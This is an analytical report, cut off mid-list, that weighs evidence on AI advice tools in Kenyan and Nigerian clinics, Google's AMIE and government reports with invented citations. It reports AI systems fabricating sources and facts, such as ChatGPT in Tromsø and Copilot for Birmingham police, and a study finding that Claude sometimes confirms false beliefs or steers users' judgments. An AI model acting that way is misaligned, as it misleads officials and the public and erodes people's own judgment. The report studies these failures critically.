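In a working clinic, patients arrive without a written summary, and others are waiting outside. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case from Nairobi, where clinician Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six people an hour. Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Then the AI tool displayed a yellow box on her screen with advice to check his heart because it was beating too fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

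The box came from AI Consult, an advice tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One good catch can't show whether patients generally do better with the tool, but researchers have also tested it in two large studies at Penda Health, the clinic network where Njeri works.

### Green, yellow and red alerts

Penda runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training but no medical degree, see most of the patients. AI Consult is built into the software in which they keep patients' records. Each time an officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action:

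- **Green** means that it found no problem. The officer sees only a check mark.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the officer can choose whether to read the advice.
- **Red** means a possible danger to the patient, such as missing vital signs. The officer has to open the alert and acknowledge it before continuing, but doesn't have to follow it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to ask for advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. For the second version, Penda tried checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward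 to take back. The team also had to make red alerts rarer, because officers may start ignoring alerts that appear too often.

### Fewer errors in the records

In 2025, Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 patient visits with 106 clinicians, about half of whom had the AI Consult tool. Independent doctors reviewed visit records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

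Patients reported a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Part of the improvement may be in the records alone. The largest fall, 32%, was in errors in taking the patient's history. If an officer always asks about allergies but writes down the answer only when an alert reminds her, reviewers will find one fewer error even though the patient gets the same care. The measured benefit was larger when GPT-4.1, rather than doctors, graded the visits, with 22% fewer treatment errors. An AI grader may especially favor the kind of record that a related model prompts officers to write.

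Among clinicians who used AI Consult, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were improving. The clinicians may also have been learning which omissions set off an alert, which isn't quite the same as improving. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

### The randomized trial

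Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The trial wasn't fully independent of Penda, because three Penda staff members worked on both studies and two of them held stock options in the company. But outside researchers did the statistical analysis, and OpenAI, which had helped Penda develop the tool, had no part in designing or analyzing the trial.

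The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group their officer was in. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors, who also didn't know the groups, decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

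Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where odds are failures divided by successes. A ratio below 1 favors the AI group, so the interval is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a small harm.

The panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and gave those with AI Consult higher ratings for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But Agweyu and colleagues found little change in particular decisions. Officers were about as likely as before to use antibiotics correctly for fever, to diagnose high blood pressure, and to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both.

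The model cost four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The team acknowledges that this small saving leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher in the AI Consult group than in the other group before adjustment, and 23% lower after it. Michigan Public reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had eight more failures.

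The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomized officers rather than clinics, and with only about six officers per clinic, chance could put most of a clinic's patients in one group. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients were in the group without AI and 90 in the group with it. At Kawangware, the figures were 24 and 329. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there would have more failures even if the AI had no effect.

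Here is an invented example in which AI advice prevents a fifth of failures at each of two clinics.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without AI | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |
| Failures with AI | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

Patients do better with AI at both clinics, but the AI group does worse overall because more of its patients went to clinic B. This is called Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic means comparing patients within each clinic before combining the results. The trial's analysis also adjusted for the individual officer, so that one busy officer with many failures couldn't dominate the result.

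The adjusted figure is the better estimate for this reason, but the explanation is an inference, because the paper doesn't discuss the reversal or give the number of failures at each clinic. The paper reports that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored AI Consult. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

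### What the trial could have detected

Agweyu and colleagues enrolled enough patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Few tools in medicine halve the failure rate, and their best estimate for the AI tool was about five fewer failures per 1,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

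Two weeks is also a short follow-up. If Njeri had missed the boy's heart defect, his cold would probably still have cleared up within 14 days, and the visit would have counted as a success in a trial like this one. The comparison group may also have been unusually good. Penda already audits its clinicians, and some of those without AI Consult had probably learned from using its first version.

The trial therefore shows neither that the tool is useless nor that it is safe, although the paper's summary uses the word "safe". Seventeen patients without AI Consult and 14 with it died or went to hospital, and reviewers blamed none of these cases on the tool. But a trial with so few serious events could easily miss a rare harm, as Agweyu and colleagues say in their discussion.

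### Good advice that clinicians didn't follow

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts.

The panel judged whether each officer was right to follow the alert as far as she did, or right to ignore it. It found 71.6% of these decisions "not justified", but this is not the share of patients who got bad treatment. The counts in the paper show where the panel disagreed.

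| What the officer did | Alerts | Panel thought this was justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the alert fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel considered 716 decisions unjustified, and in 701 of them the officer had followed the alert only partly or not at all. At most 82 of those 701 can have involved neutral or bad advice, since the panel rated only 82 alerts that way. So in at least 619 of the 1,000 cases, the advice was good and the panel thought the officer should have done more with it. Over-trust was rare compared with this under-use, as the panel objected in only 15 cases where an officer had fully followed an alert.

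Some of these decisions were probably more sensible than they looked. The panel read records, while the officer had met the patient and may have known that he couldn't pay for another test. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and says the rest is rarely wrong. Even a safe and appropriate suggestion may not be worth the time when another patient is waiting.

Under-use could also hide a real benefit. Suppose following every alert would cut treatment failures from 20 to 12 per 1,000 patients, but officers follow only enough alerts to get half of that benefit. Failures would fall to 16 per 1,000, a smaller change than the trial could reliably detect.

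The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often a green check mark reassured an officer who had made a mistake.

### The same plans, judged in two ways

The Kenyan studies leave open whether better records mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) examined this closely in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient went through these steps in early 2025:

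1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and wrote a plan, including a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. An LLM, which the paper doesn't name, commented on the plan, and the worker wrote a revised version.
3. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately, without seeing either plan, and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered extra laboratory tests for malaria, anemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms.
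5. The doctor compared the worker's two plans, labeled A and B, without being told which one came after the AI's comments.

This design has several advantages. Each worker serves as her own comparison, so differences between the two plans can't come from one group having better workers or sicker patients. The person judging the plans has examined the patient and can notice a symptom that the worker missed. The laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion. A bad plan can't hurt anyone, because the clinic doesn't use the workers' plans for treatment.

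The workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33% after getting the AI's advice. After 95% of visits, they said the AI had helped them provide better care.

The doctors who had examined the patients saw little difference between the original and revised plans. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the share fell by about one percentage point after the AI's comments, a change that could be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a necessary medicine (about 36% instead of 38%), but they included more tests that the doctors thought useless. These comparisons cover about 450 patients, because a software fault had revealed the order of the plans for earlier patients.

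Three academic doctors then read the records of 59 of the patients, and two of them judged each case. Abaluck and colleagues had picked cases in which the clinic doctor saw serious harm in the first plan or a big difference between the two plans, so the figures don't represent all the patients. But they do allow a comparison of how clinic doctors and academic doctors judged the same plans.

| | Academic doctors, from the records | Doctors who examined the patients |
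|---|---|---|
| Found an error in the original plan | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the AI's comments | −16 points | −4 points (not significant) |
| Thought the revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Thought the original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, they saw no difference in harm. If Abaluck and colleagues had used only the academic doctors, they would have reported that AI advice clearly improved care.

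### Why reading records can overstate the benefit

A reviewer who reads a record can check whether the plan fits what the worker wrote, but not whether the worker left out something important. Suppose a worker records a fever and a headache but doesn't notice the patient's stiff neck. The AI suggests a malaria test, plenty of fluids and a return visit if the fever continues. The record looks thorough, and the reviewer approves it. A doctor who had felt the stiff neck would recognize that the patient may have meningitis and that the plan is wrong.

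That can't fully explain the disagreement in Kano, because the academic doctors could also read the clinic doctor's own notes and the test results. Much of the disagreement seems to come from patients with high blood pressure. The AI often led workers to do more about high blood pressure, and the academic doctors gave more credit for this than the clinic doctors did. The AI's instructions were to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, but the sample reply that Abaluck and colleagues publish, for a patient with a joint problem, begins with a blood pressure reading.

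Either group of doctors could be right about these patients. The academic doctors had more training and may have been better at judging the risk of a stroke ten years away. The clinic doctors had met the patients and may have known who was likely to take a pill every day for years. In the Kenyan studies, no second doctor had examined the patient, so the reviewers were less likely to notice what a record left out.

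The clinic doctors were not perfect judges either. The extra tests showed that 49 patients had anemia. The workers' original plans would have tested four of them and the revised plans five, but the doctors tested only four. If the AI had correctly suggested a test that the doctor hadn't thought of, the doctor might have called the suggestion useless.

The laboratory results are therefore the most useful check, and they also show little benefit. Counting only patients with a known result, the AI's comments led workers to add 24 anemia tests and 14 urinary infection tests, and one of each was positive. Workers also dropped 23 malaria tests, a reasonable saving in the dry season, when few people have malaria, but one of those tests would have been positive. In that case, the AI had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the malaria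 drug.

No patient received the workers' plans, so the study can't show how those plans would have affected patients' health. The workers also knew that a doctor would take over, and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to one. They might have checked the advice more carefully if treatment had depended on it.

### Picking the helpful suggestions

People often defend AI advice by saying that a person will filter out the bad suggestions. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5 classify each suggested change (3.8 per patient) by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the clinic doctor's.

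| Effect of the suggestion | Suggestions per patient | Followed by the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the doctor's plan | 1.98 | 0.74 (37%) |
| Further from the doctor's plan | 1.32 | 0.44 (34%) |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 (19%) |

If the doctor's plan is taken as the standard, the workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have helped and 34% of those that would have made things worse. Schemmer and colleagues found similar results with hotel reviews. The skin doctors in the CORA study were much better at telling good advice from bad.

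It also means that telling the workers to follow more of the advice wouldn't have helped much, since they would have adopted both good and bad suggestions. In Kenya, though, the panel rated more than nine in ten red alerts as appropriate, so following more of them would probably have improved care. However, the two studies used different standards, and a panel could still consider a suggestion appropriate when it departs from one doctor's plan.

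Abaluck and colleagues also tested whether poor notes had misled the AI. They replaced the worker's description of the patient with the doctor's and asked the AI to comment again. Its suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

### AMIE with real patients

Google's AMIE talks to patients before they see a doctor. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it with 100 patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston between April and November 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest.

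Each patient had already booked an urgent appointment. Up to five days before it, the patient typed answers to AMIE's questions and received a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor got the transcript and a summary. A second doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger, became distressed or asked to end it.

Nobody had to stop a chat with AMIE. The supervising doctors did flag one piece of invented information and add a clinical clarification in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. One doctor also worried that seeing lymphoma on the list had made a patient anxious (Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026)). The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care, so it didn't test whether AMIE would send someone to hospital in time.

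Ninety-eight patients went on to see their doctor. Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven conditions in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and first in 56%.

The 90% may be too high, because the final diagnosis wasn't always independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it was a doctor's conclusion. Many of those doctors had read AMIE's list before the appointment. If a doctor was persuaded by the list that a cough was due to acid reflux, and the cough then went away by itself, the final diagnosis would be reflux and AMIE would be counted as correct. AMIE did somewhat better in these 52 cases than in the 46 that a test had confirmed, though the difference could be chance.

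In a blinded comparison, other doctors rated AMIE's diagnoses about as good as those of the patients' own doctors. They rated its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate, but less practical and less cost-effective. The patients' doctors had more information, since they could examine the patient, look up old records and read what AMIE had learned, while AMIE had only the chat. Being unable to examine patients gave AMIE more reason to order scans, which may explain some of the extra cost, but a plan that costs too much or doesn't suit the clinic is still worse.

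Doctors who had read the AMIE transcript said it helped them prepare in 33 of 44 cases, and in 25 they thought it might have changed what they did. The study had no control group of similar patients who saw their doctor without talking to AMIE first, so nobody can tell whether any changes were improvements. The health workers in Kano were even more enthusiastic about their AI, but their plans hardly improved.

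Google has planned a study that could answer this. Schaekermann and Chen announced it in February 2026 in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The study, which still needed ethics board approval then, would randomly assign patients across the United States who use Included Health, an online medical provider, to conversational AI or standard care. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) mentioned the partnership in July, and Google doesn't appear to have published any results since. Microsoft's planned hospital study of MAI-DxO is also still to come.

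### Could cities run such a trial?

It is unclear whether anyone has run a comparable trial of AI advice on planning or policy. In the best-known studies, Ying and colleagues had experts rate a model's method for studying a road toll, and the field experiment with public-sector workers measured how well and how fast they did their tasks. Neither study followed a decision to its effect on residents.

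A trial that did so would be harder to run than the one in Kenya. Researchers could randomly give an AI adviser to half of 100 towns, but each town might make only five major building decisions a year. That would give the trial 500 decisions in a year, compared with more than 9,000 patients in Kenya. Suppose 20% of projects normally turn out much too large or too small, and the adviser reduces this to 15%. A trial of 500 decisions would probably miss the difference, and researchers would have to wait years to find out which projects were the wrong size. A few fast-growing towns in one group could also distort the result, as the clinics may have done in Kenya.

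The Kano design would be easier to copy. A planner would write a plan for a district, read the AI's comments and revise it. An engineer who had surveyed the same streets would then compare the two versions without knowing which came first. Flow meters in the sewers could replace the laboratory tests. The engineer would know about the groundwater leaking into the old pipes, even if the planner had not mentioned it to the AI.

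## Records and surveys of everyday use

Researchers running a trial decide in advance what to measure, but an AI's mistakes in everyday use usually become known only if somebody notices and complains. The best-documented mistakes so far are invented sources in official reports, because anyone with a library catalog can check whether a book exists. A bad forecast of pupil numbers in the same kind of report would be much harder to spot.

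### Eight schools in Tromsø

In early 2025, the Norwegian city of Tromsø had to cut its spending by hundreds of millions of kroner and proposed closing eight schools. It published the plan for public consultation on February 18, with a background document that cited research on topics including school size. Teacher trainers at the local university looked for some of this research and couldn't find it. In March, the newspaper iTromsø reported that the sources didn't exist. *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation from the newspaper's side.

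The city hired the consultancy PwC to find out what had happened. According to PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), the project group encouraged members to use AI to make the writing easier, and they mostly used ChatGPT from private accounts. Someone had ChatGPT summarize a finished text about school sizes and then asked it for sources. PwC lists seven that ChatGPT invented.

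Someone asked in a comment on the working draft whether AI had generated the sources, but no single person was responsible for quality, and nobody followed it up properly. The writers started checking the reference list but never finished, partly because their deadline had moved forward by two days. Managers received the documents on a Friday and presented them the following Monday. The city had already told staff in its AI policy never to assume that AI text was correct, but it had not trained them in the policy.

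PwC concluded that the invented sources didn't affect the proposal, because the council had decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. This is a good reason to think that ChatGPT didn't cause the policy of closing schools, but a weaker one to think that it had no influence on which eight the city picked. After months of appeals, iTromsø obtained the chat logs and reported that somebody had asked ChatGPT which schools could close. Giske and colleagues add that the project leader had told ChatGPT not to check the text and sources. Asking the question doesn't prove that anyone followed the answer. But PwC also found no explanation in the proposal of how the city had weighed the council's principles, so residents couldn't tell how it had arrived at its list.

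If PwC is right, the research chapter was included only for appearance. The city had asked residents to respond to a case for closing their schools, and part of the evidence in that case came from a request for references to support text that was already written.

The city stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that the director responsible for education resigned. The city's chief executive left later in the year, after a separate scandal over illegal purchasing.

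The same dispute also produced a better example of AI helping to compare options. The newspaper iTromsø had built a tool that searched thousands of pages of city documents and pointed to the passages behind each answer. Its journalists used the tool to work out the cost per pupil at every school, and the city then copied their figures into its report. With help from an AI coding assistant, the journalists also made a map showing that some children's journeys could exceed the limits of 45 minutes for primary pupils and 60 minutes for older ones. This is the newspaper's account of its own work and gives no error rate, but a reader can check a cost per pupil against the school's budget.

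### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system it uses to enforce the obligations of people on welfare. Deloitte's July 2025 report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025), errors that lack of training can't explain.

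In a letter to the Finance Department that September, Deloitte (2025) explained how it had used AI. The client had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analyzing computer code, the part of the job that looked risky, but the wrong citations came from a seemingly clerical task. Just before publication, staff gave AI tools the complete list of sources and the draft citations to complete in the required style. Deloitte wrote that the whole team had been trained in the responsible use of AI, and that its review of the output had corrected some errors but missed others.

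Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two letters are hard to reconcile, and the lesson of the case depends on which is right. If trained staff carried out the normal review and still missed invented papers, the review needs to change, but if they skipped part of it, following the existing rule might have been enough.

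Deloitte repaid A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, or about 22%, according to Finance Department figures given to the Senate and quoted in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The $290,000 refund reported in some later coverage is probably a mistake, since Paoli gives that figure as the price of the whole report in US dollars. The employment department (DEWR) published a corrected version of the report in October 2025, but its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that it had to replace that version too, in February 2026.

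### Newfoundland's 3%

In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a ten-year education plan that had cost $755,000. At least 15 of its roughly 450 sources were fake, including a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) traced the film to a University of Victoria style guide, where it was a made-up example to show students how to format a citation.

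Nobody has established who added the fake references. The education minister at the time called the idea that AI had written the plan "preposterous" (VOCM, 2025). The two professors who led the work said they could only assume this happened within government. After a change of government, the department acknowledged that AI had generated the false references, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The province took the plan off its website and paid an editing firm to check every reference.

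The same newspaper then found at least four nonexistent citations in the province's health staffing plan, which Deloitte had written for $1.6 million. Some of the fake studies carried the names of real researchers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). A reader who recognizes the name of an expert on nursing shortages is less likely to look the study up.

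The minister defended the education plan by saying that only about 3% of its sources were false. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the plan depended on them, since one fake study could be the only support for an expensive recommendation. A quick spot check is also a poor safeguard, because with 15 fakes among 450 sources, someone who looks up ten at random has only about a 29% chance of finding any. Checking all 450 at five minutes each would take about 38 hours, which is not much for a plan that took 18 months.

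### Three cases from 2026

In April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy that would have set up new watchdogs and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI (Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026)). At least six of its 67 sources were invented. The cabinet had approved the draft for public comment, and the communications department learned of the fake sources only when the news site News24 exposed them. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and said the most likely explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them (TimesLIVE's *Minister Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy* (2026)). Two officials were suspended while the department investigated, and a panel of experts will check the references and guide a new draft, according to *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught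 AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*.

In the United States, suspect sources supported a policy that had already taken effect. The health department announced new rules in June 2026 for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, and canceled 53 of 66 existing grants. A federal judge found that of seven articles cited in the grant documents, two appeared to be invented and three weren't in the journals named (HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026)). He called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations. That suspicion is reasonable, but the errors don't prove that anyone used AI. He also objected, among other things, that the department had imposed conditions Congress didn't intend. He put the new rules on hold during the lawsuit but did not restore the canceled grants, worth about $67 million (Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens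 Pregnant*).

The third case began in October 2025, when a safety group in Birmingham, England, advised Aston Villa not to sell tickets to visiting fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. After public criticism, the group asked the force for a written report so that it could reconsider its advice. The report mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

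The chief constable told inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force hadn't used AI to prepare the report. But according to Cooke's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), another member of the force told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds that some of the force's main claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query.

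The imaginary match did not cause the ban, which the group first decided on October 16, eight days before it received the report. Cooke found that the force had overstated the Israeli fans' part in the Amsterdam disorder and blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The report also put the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000. The Dutch police said that they had deployed 1,200, and that the 5,000 they had mentioned referred to a match in Paris. People can make that kind of mistake without AI. Copilot seems to have supplied more material for a view that the force already held, and officers had little reason to question it because it agreed with them. The Dutch police officers in the predictive policing experiment behaved in much the same way.

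The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, and the former chief constable and three others face a misconduct investigation (Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026)).

| Document | Known false or untraceable material | Who exposed it | What happened to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø school plan | 7 sources | University staff and the press | City withdrew the plan |
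| Australian welfare system review | Several papers and a court quotation | Academics and the press | Department published corrected versions |
| Newfoundland education plan | At least 15 of about 450 sources | The press | Province took the plan down for checking |
| South African AI policy | At least 6 of 67 sources | The press | Minister withdrew the draft |
| US grant rules | 5 of 7 articles | A judge, in a lawsuit | Rules on hold, canceled grants not restored |
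| Birmingham police report | A football match and other claims | The press and inspectors | Ban stayed in place |

In each case, outsiders exposed the errors. Internal checks may have caught others, since a fake that a colleague deletes before publication doesn't make the news. Sound reports don't make the news either, so the cases can't show how often AI-assisted reports go wrong. Six bad reports would be an alarming share of 20 but a tiny share of 10,000, and nobody knows how many officials have used AI for such work without incident.

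These records also overrepresent mistakes that are easy to prove. A planner who finds an invented regulation, like those in the planning tests, can show that it isn't in the code. No catalog will show that an adviser persuaded a council to build a clinic when a sewer would have done more good.

### What surveys can add

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people use AI at work. In a late-2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of doctors said they used some form of AI, but only 12% used it to help with diagnosis, and paperwork was a more common use. In an earlier survey of British public service workers, 22% used generative AI and 45% knew of its use in their area of work (Bright et al., *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector*, 2024). Both surveys are old by the standards of this technology, and use has probably grown since.

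Survey answers about checking an AI's output deserve more doubt than answers about using it. Most people know they are supposed to check, and a doctor who glances at a reference may honestly say that she verifies her sources. People also misjudge their own habits, as most users did in the study of "oracle" requests.

Managers may know even less about AI use. The chief constable denied that his force had used AI when a colleague had used it, and the group in Tromsø worked mostly from private accounts. A survey of the heads of such organizations would miss much of this use.

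### One patient with bromide poisoning

A case report in a medical journal has become the standard example of harm from AI health advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. The man spent three weeks in hospital.

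Blood tests left little doubt about the poisoning, but the chatbot's role is less certain because the doctors never saw the man's conversation with it. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide and said that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a correct answer to a question that didn't mention he planned to eat the substitute. Many participants in the study by Bean and colleagues also left out facts that the chatbot needed.

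A single case can prove that something is possible and show doctors what to look for. A psychiatrist who has read this one may ask a paranoid patient about his diet and where he gets his health advice. But one case can't show how many people chatbots have harmed or talked out of a dangerous idea. An answer from ChatGPT 3.5 also reveals little about the models of late 2026.

The patient-safety organization ECRI put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. The list reflects experts' judgment of what deserves attention rather than a count of injuries.

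### How often people hand over their judgment

Studies of large samples of conversations can do what case reports can't, because they include the uneventful ones. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team of four that included two Anthropic researchers, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?* An AI classifier looked for signs that a conversation might leave the user less able to think or act for herself, which they call disempowerment potential. They distinguished three forms:

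| What could happen to the user | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Her beliefs become less accurate, for example because Claude confirms a conspiracy theory | About 1 in 1,300 |
| She adopts value judgments that aren't her own, for example about whether her partner is a bad person | About 1 in 2,100 |
| She acts against her own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote for her | About 1 in 6,000 |

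Mild forms were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. These rates are far lower than the share of oracle requests in the experiment on personal decisions, but that experiment asked everyone to discuss a personal decision and counted ordinary requests for a verdict. Most people who use Claude want help with something like code or an email, and have no judgment of this kind to delegate.

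A rate as low as 1 in 2,100 can still affect many people, since it means about 480 severe cases in every million conversations. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential, much as people in the oracle study preferred answers that gave a verdict.

The word "potential" is important because the classifier had only the conversation as input. It could detect that Claude had drafted a harsh message to someone's sister, but usually not whether the user had sent it or would have written something harsher alone. The rates also come from one company's product. A council officer asking about sewers might defer to it much more or much less often than the average user.

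### Doctors' skills without the tool

People who use an adviser every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence, from Poland, concerns an image tool that marks possible bowel growths on the video during a colonoscopy. The tool is not a broad adviser, and doctors don't ask it questions.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers that began using AI tools for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. They looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the tools arrived with the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

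If the patients were similar, doctors missed adenomas in about six more people per 100. The suggested explanation is that doctors who get used to a tool that points out growths search less carefully when it is off.

This is less certain because, in the same study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI switched on, also lower than before the tools arrived. Loss of skill might explain that too, if it outweighed the tool's help, but something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the workload. The four centers did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they could pick up a careless habit in that time.

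The study is therefore a good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't show how much skill they lose. The risk could take a different form with a broad adviser. A doctor who always reads the AI's differential diagnosis first may get less practice at making her own, and a planner who always starts from the AI's list of projects may get less at noticing what a district lacks. Hospitals could test for this by having doctors work through a few cases each month without the adviser and comparing the results over several years.

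## Tests of ways to reduce over-trust, and what regulators require

A remedy for over-trust can stop people following bad advice simply by making them ignore all advice, including the good. Tests should therefore count how many right suggestions people reject as well as how many wrong ones. They should also measure the time a remedy adds, because one that doubles the length of a visit won't last in a clinic that sees six people an hour. Few tests so far measure all three.

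### A traffic light beside the advice

A warning helps doctors tell good advice from bad only if it appears more often with bad advice. In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning signal on 72 doctors with training in AI use. Each doctor worked through six vignettes and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

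The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points in the university's earlier trial, so the signals may have prevented about half of that drop. The comparison is rough because the trials used different models, and the confidence interval allows for anything from a tenth of the drop to nearly all of it.

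The trial's registry entry explains how the light works. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The software averages the three ratings and compares the result with ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests:

- **Red** means that the average is below that accuracy.
- **Orange** means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
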